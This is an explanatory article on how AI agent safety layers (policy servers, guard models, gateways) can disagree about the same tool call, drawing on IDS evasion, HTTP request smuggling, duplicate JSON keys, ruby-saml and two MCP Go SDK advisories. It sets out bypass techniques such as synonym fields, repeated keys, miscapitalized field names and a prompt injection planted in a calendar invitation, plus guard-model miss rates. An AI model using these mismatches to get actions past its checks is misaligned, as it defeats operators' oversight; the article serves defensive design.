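# Ambiguous interfaces between AI safety components

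## The parts of a layered AI safety stack and the messages between them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Because nobody can fully predict what a model will do, developers add safety components to agents: programs that can block an action, servers that hold the rules, models that label text as safe or unsafe, and operating-system restrictions on what a running program can access. These components are usually separate software, often from different vendors, and they work together by passing messages. If two of them interpret the same message differently, a forbidden action can go through even though every component works as designed.

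MITRE's *CWE-435*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general problem, in which two entities behave correctly when they run independently but cause incorrect behavior when integrated into a larger system. MITRE notes that this family of weaknesses appears to be "under-studied". Agents have many points where it can occur, since one action may pass through five or six components before it has any effect in the world.

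### The path of one tool call

In a hypothetical example, an online shop lets its AI customer-service agent refund up to 500 dollars without human approval. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the agent sets out to refund 120 dollars.

The model cannot move money itself and can only write a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the call names the refund tool and gives an order number, an amount of 120 and a currency. Many agents use the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. In MCP, each tool comes with an input schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it expects (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The model fills in those arguments after reading the schema, the shop's instructions, the customer's messages and the results of earlier calls. Nobody has authorized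 the refund at this point. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, stresses that the model only proposes an action and that the system around it must authorize it.

The tool call goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes on messages and carries out tool calls. The harness has more context than any other component because it holds the whole conversation. It hands the call to an enforcement point, the component that can stop an action or let it through. Older network designs put the enforcement point between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at the action, where it can stop an agent from moving funds even if the agent has lawful access to the data. MCP has no built-in enforcement point, as Microsoft pointed out in April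 2026 when it introduced a toolkit to supply one. Whoever builds the agent has to add it.

The enforcement point often relies on a separate policy server, which decides from written rules whether an action may proceed. The enforcement point may send the server a condensed version of the call. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a program reduces every outgoing action to a subject, an action and a resource, and the policy engine evaluates those three items. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, uses the example of a refund tool with a 500-dollar limit. Its rule checks the user's name, the tool and one argument field, "amount". A policy server of this sort would receive the service agent's request to refund 120 without any information about the kettle, and a field that the rule does not mention would not affect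 the result.

A policy server, guard model or other check returns a verdict, which is often more than yes or no. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that can allow a call, deny it or prompt a person. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) adds the option of changing the arguments before the call runs. In that design, the change happens after the policy check, so the tool executes a message that differs from the one the policy engine evaluated.

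Some stacks also send the call to a guard model, which labels text or a proposed action as safe or unsafe. Its designers choose its input. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the guard model for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. This guard receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers strip out the agent's prose so that it cannot influence the guard's decision, and tool results because hostile instructions tend to enter through them. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the guard cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job or made it up. Some calls, including file reads and edits inside the project directory, skip the guard. In the shop, a guard built this way would read the complaint and the refund call, but not the order record that shows the kettle's price.

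If every check allows the call, it runs inside a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on the files, programs and network that a running action can reach. The sandbox can detect that a process opened a connection to the payment service, but not the dollar amount of the refund. The refund tool then receives the full arguments and a credential. The Model Context Protocol requires tool servers to validate all inputs, and it separates errors in the request from errors in carrying it out, such as a value out of range. The harness should pass execution errors back to the model, which can adjust the arguments and try again. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards cannot stop the payment.

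Where the enforcement point sits matters a good deal. Surapani and colleagues count at least six possible places and follow one example through several of them. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to email salary data to an outside address. A guard next to the model receives the proposed email but can't trace it to the invitation unless another component supplies that history. A gateway in front of the email service finds a valid credential and an external recipient, so it must either block all outside mail or let this email through. Only a check inside the software that runs the whole workflow can block the email because of where the request came from, but only a check at the service can stop a call that bypasses that software. They conclude that "no single placement both sees the workflow and controls the boundary".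 This is a good argument for having several layers, though each layer then depends on information from the others.

### Four ways to disagree about a refund

The agent in the shop example might instead propose something larger. The rule has not changed, and each component works as its own documentation describes.

**Lenient parsing** means accepting input that breaks the format's rules and guessing what the sender meant. Suppose the model writes the amount as the text "900 dollars" where the format calls for a number. The refund tool parses leniently and reads this as 900, but the policy server accepts only numbers and rejects the field. If the server also rejects the call, the worst result is a delay. If it instead discards the field and evaluates the rest of the call, it finds no amount above 500 and lets the tool refund 900 dollars.

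**Synonym fields** are differently written field names that at least one component treats as the same field. Suppose the refund tool once called its main argument "total" and now calls it "amount", but still accepts the old name and uses it when both appear. The policy server reads only "amount". If a call has an amount of 40 and a total of 900, the policy server reads it as a 40-dollar refund, while the tool reads it as a 900-dollar refund.

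A **silent default** is a value or decision that a component fills in, without reporting it, when information is missing, late or unreadable. For example, a model might leave the currency out of a refund request. The policy server treats the amount as US dollars because the limit is in dollars, while the refund tool uses the currency of the original order, which was in British pounds. Either default would be sensible if both components used it. Because they differ, a refund of 450 passes the check and the customer receives 450 pounds, which is over the limit whenever a pound is worth more than about 1.11 dollars.

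**Mismatched categories** can occur even when both components parse a message perfectly. Suppose the agent issues an 800-dollar "goodwill credit", which the customer can withdraw as cash. The agent and the policy server read every field the same way, but the server applies the limit to refunds, and its list of refund operations does not include credits. The shop's accountants and the manager who asked for the limit would both call this credit a refund.

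All of these cases can happen without an attacker. A model might write "total" because it has seen an old tool description, or try a different tool after getting an error. An attacker who knows about the mismatch can also trigger it deliberately.

Security engineers call it a parser differential when two programs extract different meanings from the same input. The "total" case is the clearest of the four. The goodwill credit is not a parser differential, because the programs agree on the content and differ only on what it counts as. The nearest broader category is MITRE's *CWE-436*, "Interpretation Conflict", in which one product handles inputs differently from another and so acts on a wrong picture of the other's state. The October 2026 edition of CWE lists parser differentials as their own class under CWE-436. According to the CWE-436 entry, interpretation conflicts generally occur in proxies,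 firewalls and other intermediaries that allow, deny or modify traffic, which is the job of an enforcement point. Network security engineers have dealt with these conflicts since the 1990s.

A 2026 change to the Model Context Protocol created the same hazard. Clients now copy some fields of a tool call into the headers of the web request, where a gateway can read them without opening the body. A server that reads the body must reject any request in which the header and body differ, because components might otherwise "rely on different sources of truth". The standard also had to specify that 42 and 42.0 count as the same number.

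When a check does not work at all, a system fails open if it lets the action proceed and fails closed if it blocks it. MITRE's *CWE-636* treats failing open as a weakness and explains that designers choose it because they want the product to "fail functional", which keeps support costs down. In the gateway design of *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), tool calls fail when the gateway is unavailable. If the shop's system fails closed, customers wait for their money whenever the policy server is down, and a manager will eventually ask an engineer to change that.

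An interface contract precisely states what a message may contain, what it means and what each side does when it is missing or invalid. An MCP input schema covers part of this. It can require a currency and require the amount to be a number, but it does not specify whether a goodwill credit is a refund or what the enforcement point should do if the verdict never arrives.

### Telling an interface failure from other failures

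Plenty of things go wrong in these systems that have nothing to do with interfaces, and they call for different repairs.

The rule in AWS's refund example contains a small error. The stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. Every component reads the number correctly, so the fix is to correct the comparison in the rule.

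A weak classifier receives the right information but misclassifies it. Anthropic tested its guard model on 52 real actions by Claude Code that went further than the user wanted, and the full pipeline let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Better interfaces between components would not fix this kind of error.

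However, some of the errors counted against a classifier may be caused by its interface. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, devised against the same guard. Anthropic strengthened the guard mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Sending code to a repository may be routine or a leak depending on who can read it, and the guard can't work that out by reasoning if the message doesn't include it.

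Testing each component separately will find a broken one, such as a policy server that crashes or a refund tool that pays twice, but it will not find an interface failure, in which every component passes its own tests. To distinguish the two, an investigator can give the disputed message to each component alone and compare the result with that component's documentation. If every result matches but an improper refund was still paid, the fault is in the interface. MITRE warns that this distinction can blur where products depart from their specifications or where no standard exists. For example, a refund tool that corrects badly formatted amounts breaks no rule if no specification covers them. Agent enforcement is in roughly this position, since Surapani and colleagues found no standard placement or protocol that puts every tool call through an independent check.

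### Why another layer may add little

The usual argument for layers is that the miss rates of independent checks multiply. If one check misses a tenth of bad actions and a second, independent check also misses a tenth, together they miss only one in a hundred.

Independence between two checks is hard to achieve even when both judge the same thing. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%, while the guard model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 that the guard missed, people caught 6, or about 5%. If the two checks had been independent, people would have caught about 16. These were testers in a practice environment, and people guarding their own systems may well be more careful, but the overlap in what both missed is still a reason not to multiply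 error rates.

The multiplication does not apply to an interface failure. Suppose the policy server and the guard model both read a cleaned-up copy of the call that shows a refund of 40 dollars, while the tool reads the original and pays 900. Both checks are correct for the 40-dollar refund, but neither covers the 900-dollar payment, and a third check on the same copy would not cover it either.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let *q* be the share of bad calls whose copy looks harmless, and assume that every check passes those. Let each of *n* independent checks miss a share *m* of the rest. The share of bad calls that get through is then

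*q* + (1 − *q*) × *m*ⁿ

With *m* at 10% and *q* at 2%, one check lets through 11.8% of bad calls, two let through about 3%, and three about 2.1%. More checks cannot bring the figure below 2%. After the second or third check, the only substantial gain left comes from reducing *q*, the rate at which what the checks read differs from what the tool executes.

The layers don't all need to read the same text. Anthropic runs a separate probe over tool results before Claude Code reads them, while its guard model never receives those results. An instruction planted in a tool result has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to propose a tool call that the guard, which judges the call without having read the instruction, also accepts. The shop's sandbox, by contrast, may confine the refund process perfectly and still do nothing to enforce the 500-dollar limit, because it never receives the refund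 amount.

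## Parser differentials in network and web security before AI agents

The mismatch between "amount" and "total" in the shop example has precedents in network security. By the 1990s, administrators had begun placing programs beside or in front of their computers to inspect incoming traffic. An attacker who could make the inspecting program and the computer read the same bytes differently could get past the inspection.

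A parser is a program, or part of one, that turns raw input into structured data. Write P(*w*) for what parser P extracts from an input *w*. Two parsers P1 and P2 differ on *w* if either of these holds:

- both accept *w*, and P1(*w*) ≠ P2(*w*)
- only one of them accepts *w*

*Certified Splitting* (2026), a paper on dividing text into tokens, tests for both conditions. *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) tests for only the second, counting parsers as inconsistent when they disagree about which files to accept. The second condition is easier to test because it only requires checking whether each program accepts a file, but testing it alone would miss the "total" refund, which the policy server and the refund tool both accept.

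A parser differential does harm only if someone can send an input that the parsers read differently and the disagreement changes a decision that matters. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*, therefore treat detecting a disagreement, exploiting it and causing damage with it as successively stronger conditions.

### Intrusion detectors that reconstructed different traffic

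Network intrusion detectors in the 1990s read copies of packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, and searched them for patterns typical of known attacks. A detector first had to reassemble each message, because packets can arrive out of order, in fragments or more than once. The receiving computer reassembled the messages separately. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that an attacker could make the detector and the receiving computer reassemble different messages.

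In an insertion attack, the detector accepts a packet that the receiving computer rejects, and the extra data breaks up the pattern the detector is searching for. In an evasion attack, the computer accepts a packet that the detector rejects, so the detector's copy of the message is missing the incriminating part.

The detector and the receiving computer could also accept the same packets but reconstruct different data from them. When fragments overlapped and contained conflicting data, the data the receiver kept depended on its operating system. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux, 4.4BSD and two others kept the newer data in some overlaps. A detector with a single rule would therefore handle overlaps incorrectly for some computers on a mixed network.

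A stricter detector is less vulnerable to insertion but more vulnerable to evasion, so strictness does not solve the problem. In Ptacek and Newsham's tests of four commercial products, RealSecure and Network Flight Recorder, which skipped several validity checks, failed all three dedicated insertion tests and passed the evasion test. SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four, passed the insertion tests but failed the evasion test, in which the attack arrived in an unusual but valid packet. All four missed the attack in every fragmentation test that the researchers could run on them.

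Some of these faults were easy to fix, for example by verifying a checksum. Others arose because the detector lacked information. It cannot determine from a packet whether the receiving computer dropped it after running out of memory, or whether it expired on the way. In the notation above, the receiver computes P2(*w*, *s*), where *s* stands for its operating system, settings, current load and place in the network, while the detector has only *w*. Ptacek and Newsham call a problem ambiguous when the detector needs a second source of information to resolve it. Claude Code's guard model similarly lacks information because it never receives tool results.

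These detectors also failed open by design, since they only watched traffic, which kept flowing if they crashed. Some products could respond to an attack by blocking its source address, but Ptacek and Newsham advised operators against reacting to arbitrary attacks. An attacker could forge hostile packets that seemed to come from an important server, and the detector would then cut the network off from that server.

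### Two web servers and the end of a request

A web request usually passes through several servers. A front server may filter and distribute requests, while a back server produces the page. Requests are often sent one after another over a single connection, so the two servers must agree on where each request ends.

HTTP/1.1, a long-established version of the web's main protocol, has two ways to mark the end of a request's body. The sender can state the body's length in advance, or send it in chunks, each with its own size, and finish with a chunk of size zero. If a request contains both markings and each server follows a different one, the back server may treat the tail of the request as the start of a second and carry out both, although the front server's filter approved only one.

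*HTTP/1.1* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke) calls this technique request smuggling and defines it as exploiting differences in parsing to hide requests, "which might otherwise be blocked or disabled by policy", inside one that looks harmless. The filter's rules may be good, but the filter never applies them to the hidden request.

The double marking originated with some early programs that sent chunks together with an estimated total length so that the recipient could display a progress bar. The standard therefore gives the chunks priority over the stated length. A server may reject a message with both markings or follow the chunks alone, but either way it must close the connection afterwards. An intermediary must remove the stated length before forwarding such a message. These rules work only if every server in the chain implements them, and servers built for the older HTTP/1.0 generally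 do not understand chunks.

Nottingham (2021) told the HTTP working group that researchers had found an apparent smuggling weakness in one deployment "even if the specification's requirements are followed closely". The researchers reported that a number of servers did not reject messages with both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header. Under the draft standard, such a message only "ought to be handled as an error". Nottingham asked whether the group could make this a firmer requirement, but the standard published in 2022 kept the word "ought".

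Views of who is at fault have shifted. The first paper on the technique, which Segal (2005) announced in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*, attributed the attack in its abstract to a server's or device's failure to handle malformed requests properly. Alpay and Alpay attribute the weakness to the combination of servers, since each server's behavior may be defensible under some reading of the standard. According to PortSwigger's *HTTP Desync Attacks*, which revived the attack in 2019, researchers had long neglected it because of its reputation for difficulty and collateral damage, while the web grew more vulnerable. PortSwigger's researcher used it to compromise PayPal's login page.

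HTTP/2 marks message boundaries in a way that should have ended the problem, but many front servers translate it into HTTP/1.1 for an older server behind them. Alpay and Alpay note that this translation brings the ambiguity back. Even a well-specified format stops protecting a message once a component rewrites it.

### A JSON object with the same key twice

HTTP/1.1 has firm rules for some repeated fields. A server must reject a request that names its destination host in two fields, and it may accept a repeated length field only if all the values are identical. JSON, the text format of MCP messages and most tool calls, has no comparable rule.

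A JSON object is a collection of names, or keys, each with a value. RFC 8259, the JSON standard that Tim Bray edited in 2017, recommends that the names in an object be unique but does not require it. If a name appears twice, the standard calls the behavior of the receiving software "unpredictable" and notes that many programs keep only the last value, while others report an error or return every pair.

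Suppose the shop agent's refund call contains "amount" twice, first as 40 and then as 900. The standard allows a program to keep either value, so a policy server that keeps the first approves a 40-dollar refund, and a tool that keeps the last pays 900 dollars.

The database Apache CouchDB had a flaw of this type in 2017. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2017-12635, attributes it to differences between CouchDB's JavaScript-based and Erlang-based JSON parsers. Repeated keys in a user account record could give an ordinary user administrator rights. An MCP library has since had a related flaw involving repeated names with different spellings.

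RFC 7493 (2015) defines I-JSON, a restricted version of JSON that forbids repeated names. This ban removes the ambiguity where both sides enforce it, but a sender's promise to use I-JSON does not help if the sender is the attacker.

### One login library with two XML parsers

The two parsers can even be in the same component. When an employee signs in to an outside application through the employer's login service, the service often sends the application a signed statement that names the user. This arrangement is called SAML, and the statement is written in XML, a text format with nested elements. The statement travels through the user's browser, so the application has to check the signature to make sure the user has not changed the name. Many Ruby applications leave this check to a free library, ruby-saml.

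The login service computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the statement, puts the hash into a small block of data and signs the block. The application must then check that the signature matches the block and that the hash in the block matches the statement.

The library used two XML parsers for different parts of this work. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, Nokogiri supplied the signed block and the statement, and REXML supplied the signature and the hash. The two parsers can build "entirely different document structures" from the same XML, according to the GitHub Security Lab advisory. An attacker could therefore write a document in which each parser found a different signature section. The genuine signature then matched the genuine signed block, and the forged statement matched a forged hash that nobody had signed, so both checks passed and the attacker could log in as any user.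 The attacker needed only one valid signature from the target organization, which could come from an unprivileged account.

In late 2024, when GitHub was considering ruby-saml for its own use, an outside researcher known as ahacker1 and a GitHub employee independently noticed the double parsing. Each built an attack on a different disagreement between the parsers, and the second attack bypassed the fixes planned for the first. At least one attack caused Nokogiri to record parsing errors, but Nokogiri parsed leniently and returned a document anyway, and ruby-saml did not check the list of errors.

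GitHub concluded that the more fundamental fault was that nothing linked the two comparisons. If the library had taken the hash from the block whose signature it verified, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers. This suggests letting a program act only on the exact data that passed the check, a repair that does not depend on making parsers agree.

The maintainer released a fixed version, 1.18.0, in March 2025 and kept both parsers because removing one would have broken other software. In December, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) recorded that an incomplete fix had left versions up to 1.12.4 open to the same type of attack, though 1.18.0 was not affected.

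### When nobody can check that two parsers agree

Len Sassaman, Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued from about 2011 that such flaws follow from the way engineers design input formats. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats each format as a formal language, meaning the set of all valid inputs. A receiving program has to decide whether an input belongs to the set before acting on it. Lampesberger (2013) notes in *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML* that real protocols are often ambiguous or underspecified, and that for complex languages the decision may be impractical or even undecidable, meaning that no program can make it correctly for every input.

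The same theory covers agreement between two parsers. Computer scientists rank languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them. The simplest, regular languages, need only a fixed amount of memory. If one parser for a regular language has *m* states and another has *n*, a third program that runs both at once has at most *m* × *n* combined states to explore. If it can reach a combination in which one parser accepts and the other rejects, the path there gives an input on which they differ. If no such combination is reachable, the two parsers accept exactly the same inputs.

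*Certified Splitting* extends this method to disagreements about where tokens begin and end. Given two tokenizers that differed only in how they treat whitespace, the resulting program found a shortest input on which they disagree, a space followed by a line break. One tokenizer reads this as a single token and the other as two. The program can also prove that two tokenizers agree on every input, which testing a finite set of samples cannot do.

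Equivalence is harder to decide for formats with nested structure. It is still decidable for deterministic context-free languages, in which a parser can handle nesting without guessing, but it is undecidable for context-free languages in general. Sassaman, Bratus and colleagues concluded that designers should keep to formats for which equivalence is decidable. For other formats, testers can keep finding disagreements between parsers but have no general method for showing that none remain.

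*Systematic Parsing of X.509* (Barenghi, Mainardi and Pelosi, 2018) examined 11 million of the certificates that identify secure websites and found that about 21.5% broke the format's rules. Seven widely used security libraries each accepted between 631,000 and 1,156,000 of these invalid certificates. The researchers used one of the flaws to impersonate a website to two of the libraries. They also point out that no algorithm can determine in general whether a specification in the notation used for certificates is ambiguous.

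Undecidability rules out a method that works for every specification, but engineers can still prove properties of a particular one. Barenghi and colleagues, for example, restricted the format to standard algorithms and certificates below 4 gigabytes, wrote a grammar for what was left and generated an unambiguous parser from it.

Parsers that agree on which inputs are valid may still interpret those inputs differently. In my reading of these cases, this limits the argument at least as seriously as undecidability does.

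JSON has a simple grammar, yet two parsers can accept exactly the same objects and return different values for a repeated key. A simpler packet format also would not have enabled the intrusion detectors of 1998 to determine how much memory the receiving computer had left.

### The dispute over "be liberal in what you accept"

Much of the leniency in these cases was deliberate. Jon Postel's Internet Protocol specification of January 1980 advised programs to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they receive, which is now known as Postel's principle or the robustness principle. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) note in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that Postel had acknowledged "the possibility of differing interpretations" of the specification in the preceding sentence. He was offering a way for independently written programs to communicate despite an imperfect specification.

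Thomson and Schinazi wrote for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of Internet standards. An early draft was named "postel-was-wrong", but the published version is more measured. In it, they agree that software should survive other programs' defects and withstand attacks. They object to silently accepting input that the specification does not provide for, and especially to guessing what the sender meant.

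They argue that the harm builds up over time. If existing programs tolerate an error, a new program that makes the error still works, so its developer may never notice. Other developers then have to tolerate the error too, and eventually it becomes part of the protocol in practice. In one case, some widely deployed servers dropped secure connections whenever the opening message ended with an empty optional field, although the standard allowed one there, and every client had to avoid sending it. Strictness also sustains itself, because a faulty new program fails at once and its developer has to fix it. They want protocol communities to keep specifications up to date, return clear errors and, if necessary, exclude programs that do not comply.

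Many engineers consider the principle instrumental in the Internet's success, and even Thomson and Schinazi grant that a deployed protocol is "immeasurably more useful" than a perfect specification. Some devices can rarely or never be updated, so they would lose connectivity if other systems were strict. Tolerance also helps when ordinary people write the input, as with web pages. The Board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because of concerns about how widely the guidance applies.

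Internet routing gives defenders of leniency a good example. The original standard for BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, required a router to reset its whole session with a neighbor after one invalid update. Many operators responded more mildly, such as by treating only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted this practice and gave exact rules for each type of error. Every router could then tolerate errors in the same way, which answers much of the objection to leniency.

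The effect of strict parsing also depends on whether the security check can block input. An enforcement point that rejects everything it cannot parse may turn away some legitimate requests, but it also stops any input that only the tool would accept. SessionWall-3's strictness made it miss an attack, but would have stopped that attack if the product had been in the path of the traffic. Inputs that both sides accept but read differently remain dangerous, because rejecting malformed messages does not stop them.

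## A tool protocol library that accepted wrongly written field names

MCP messages follow the JSON-RPC 2.0 standard, which fixes the exact names of the fields in a message's outer layer. One field holds the requested operation, such as calling a tool, and another holds the details, including the tool's name and arguments. MCP's developers publish official libraries in several programming languages so that people building agents and tool servers do not have to write code to handle these messages. Until February 2026, the Go library also acted on fields whose names the standard does not allow.

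The library decoded incoming messages with Go's standard JSON decoder, which ignores letter case when it matches field names. A field name with the wrong capitalization therefore had the same effect as the correct name, and a filter that looked only for the correct name could miss it. MITRE's public record, *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), lists the flaw as CVE-2026-27896 and covers all versions of the library before 1.3.1.

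Go programmers had complained about the decoder since at least 2016. Maintainers moved the issue from one planned release to another in Go's public issue tracker, then marked it "Unplanned" in June 2018. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), published by the security firm Trail of Bits eight months before the MCP advisory, called the loose matching the decoder's most critical pitfall. The default decoders for JavaScript, Python, Rust, Ruby and Java all match names exactly, so a Go program that exchanges messages with software in another language is likely to interpret some of them differently. Go's decoder also keeps the last value when a name appears twice, even if only the earlier name is capitalized correctly, and programmers cannot switch off either behavior.

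Trail of Bits had exploited this in client systems. Its auditors repeatedly found a design in which a proxy receives each request, asks a separate authorization service whether the user may perform the action, and then forwards it. When the two services decoded the request differently, the authorization service approved one action and the proxy forwarded another. An AI agent's enforcement point and policy server divide the work in much the same way.

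### What a gateway could miss

Suppose the online shop puts a gateway in front of its refund tool. The gateway matches field names exactly, while the refund tool uses the Go library. If a message arrives with the operation field's name wrongly capitalized, the gateway finds no operation in it. A gateway that blocks everything it does not recognize would stop the message. But JSON-RPC replies have no operation field either, so a less strict gateway might treat the message as a harmless reply and forward it, and the refund tool would then carry out the operation.

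A message can also contain both the correct name and a misspelled one, with different values. This is the same problem as with "amount" and "total", except that nobody chose the second name. To stop such a message, the gateway would have to reject messages with unknown fields, as well as those missing a required field.

The advisory describes only a "potential for bypassing intermediary inspection" by a malicious MCP peer (the program at either end of the connection). The fuller text in GCVE's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026) adds that MCP's TypeScript and Python libraries would reject the same messages. A misled model could not normally send such a message by itself, because the harness writes the outer fields and the model supplies only the tool's name and arguments. An attacker would need to control a client, a tool server, or an agent that can run its own network code.

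There is no known case of real misuse. When the record appeared on February 26, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. The record, which Red Hat last updated in September 2026, contains no later report of an attack. Red Hat listed packages in four of its product lines as affected, including OpenShift AI, its platform for building and running AI models. This doesn't show that any particular gateway could be bypassed, because that depends on how the gateway reads messages and handles unfamiliar ones.

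### The second advisory

Version 1.3.1 replaced Go's decoder with one from an outside package, segmentio/encoding, that can match letter case exactly. Version 1.4.0 followed on February 27 with the same change. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec, who had reported the original flaw, then found another in the new decoder, which distinguished capitals from small letters but matched certain other wrongly written names to the correct ones.

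According to OSV's record of GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj (2026), when a message contained both a correct name and one of these variants, the library used the last value, which could override the intended message. A gateway that matched names exactly could again approve one message while the library acted on another. In its release notes for version 1.4.1, which NewReleases reproduces, the project acknowledges that the decoder it adopted to prevent such attacks "turned out to contain an issue itself". The maintainers sent a fix to the decoder's project and updated the MCP library to the fixed version.

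| | CVE-2026-27896 | GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 26, 2026 | March 19, 2026 |
| Names wrongly accepted | Those with different capitals | Certain other misspellings |
| Fixed in version | 1.3.1 | 1.4.1 |
| Severity out of 10 | 7.0 (high) | 8.2 (high) |
| Weakness classes | CWE-178, CWE-436 | CWE-1395, CWE-436 |

OSV lists every version before 1.4.1 as affected by the March flaw, although the faulty decoder was only introduced in 1.3.1. Users who promptly followed the February advice to install 1.3.1 therefore fixed the earlier flaw but became exposed to the March one.

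Both advisories list CWE-436, the class for interpretation conflicts. CWE-178 covers improper handling of letter case, which was no longer the problem in March. CWE-1395 covers reliance on a vulnerable third-party component, so it describes where the fault came from rather than its effect.

The rise in severity score from 7.0 for the February flaw to 8.2 for the March flaw is weak evidence that the March flaw was more dangerous, because the two scores count the damage differently. The scoring system rates damage to the vulnerable component separately from damage to other systems. The February score is based on no damage to the library itself and high damage to the confidentiality and integrity of other systems. The March score is based on high damage to the library's own integrity and little elsewhere, although the mechanism is nearly the same. In a parser differential, the harm comes from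 the combination of two programs, and an assessor has to assign it to one of them. Red Hat scored the February flaw with an older version of the system, assumed low damage throughout and still arrived at 7.2.

### Why a new parser can bring a new differential

The JSON-RPC standard requires a parser to accept only the exact official spelling of each field name. A decoder that ignores letter case accepts every capitalization, which gives a name of *k* letters 2ᵏ accepted spellings. A six-letter name has 64, of which the standard permits one. A gateway that matches names exactly does not recognize the other 63, even though the decoder accepts them.

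The new decoder rejected those 63 wrong names but began accepting others. A test that tried only the reported misspellings would still pass. The maintainers needed to establish that the decoder rejected every possible wrong name. A programmer can verify this for a plain comparison of two strings by reading the code, but a fast, general-purpose decoder contains far more code to check.

Compatibility adds to the difficulty. The replacement's documentation on pkg.go.dev describes it as a drop-in replacement, "tested to behave exactly like the standard library's package". This is sensible for a package that programmers adopt mainly for speed, because they can switch without rewriting anything. But when they are switching because the standard decoder violates JSON-RPC, the replacement has to be tested against JSON-RPC instead of the standard decoder's behavior.

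In September 2025, the MCP library's schema validation became strictly case-sensitive as a side effect of other fixes, according to NewReleases' *github modelcontextprotocol/go-sdk v0.5.0*. For about five months after that, the library matched field names exactly when it validated data but loosely when it decoded messages.

Operators could also have repaired the gateway. As a workaround for the February flaw, Red Hat suggested that proxies block requests with improperly capitalized field names. That rule would not have caught the March variants. A gateway that rejected every field name outside the official list would have caught both, but it would also block any new fields in MCP until its operator updated the list.

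Neither advisory mentions a change that makes the library reject correctly spelled field names that appear twice. Trail of Bits reported in 2025 that a new version of Go's own JSON package matches letter case exactly and rejects repeated names, which would prevent both problems.

### Alternative names that developers accept on purpose

Go's decoder accepted the extra names because of a general rule about letter case. Developers of agent software also add synonyms for field names one by one, often because models keep using an old or slightly wrong name and rejecting the call would interrupt the work.

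In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes several ways Claude Code handles wrongly written tool calls, which he found in its compressed code. The file-editing tool accepts older field names for the text to replace and an alternative field name for the file's location. The software also converts values of the wrong type, repairs damaged characters and drops fields it does not recognize, mostly without notice.

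Ronacher reports no security bypass from accepting wrong field names. Whether the practice is safe depends on when the harness corrects the names. If it corrects them before passing the call to the permission check and the tool, both receive the same version. But if a separate policy server receives the model's original call and looks only for the official name of the file-location field, it may find no location and apply whatever default its developers chose.

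Dropping unknown fields can also mislead the model. Ronacher had started from a puzzle in Pi, another coding agent. Its editing tool rejected calls from two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, because the calls contained invented fields. Some of the field names suggest a safety condition, such as that the text to be replaced must occur only once in the file. Pi's harness returns an error, and the model tries again. If a harness silently removes the field instead, it makes the edit without checking the condition, and the model may continue as though the condition had held.

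The failure depended heavily on context. In Ronacher's trials, fresh requests to edit a file never produced it, but Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when continuing one particular user's session. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved the rate. The text of the edit itself was correct in every invalid call Ronacher inspected. None of the older Claude models showed the problem, nor did any of the OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tried.

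Ronacher favors training as the explanation. If Anthropic trains models inside Claude Code or a similar harness, a slightly malformed call still completes the task and earns the reward, so training does little to discourage stray fields. Thomson and Schinazi described how tolerance lets errors spread among human developers of network software, and here errors would spread through a model's training instead. The explanation fits the difference between older and newer models, but it remains a guess because Anthropic does not publish its training environments and the measured failure rate comes from a single session.

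The invented fields disappeared when Ronacher turned on strict mode. In this mode, the software that generates the model's output blocks any field that the tool's schema does not permit. Anthropic limits how complex tool definitions may be in strict mode, which Ronacher presumes is why Claude Code does not use it. Strict mode constrains only the model's output, so it would not have stopped a hostile MCP peer from sending misspelled fields.

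Settings files can also accept more than one name for the same setting, including settings that control safety components. In April 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, replaced a group of old names with one official name for each setting. The release notes in NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.4.5* list among them settings for the sandbox, the browser's access to private networks and which chat channels may reach the agent. OpenClaw still accepts the old names when it loads an existing file, so users' installations don't break, and a repair tool can rewrite them. Until users run the repair, an auditing program that searches only for the official names could miss a setting that is in force.

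### Fragments of a tool call that became files

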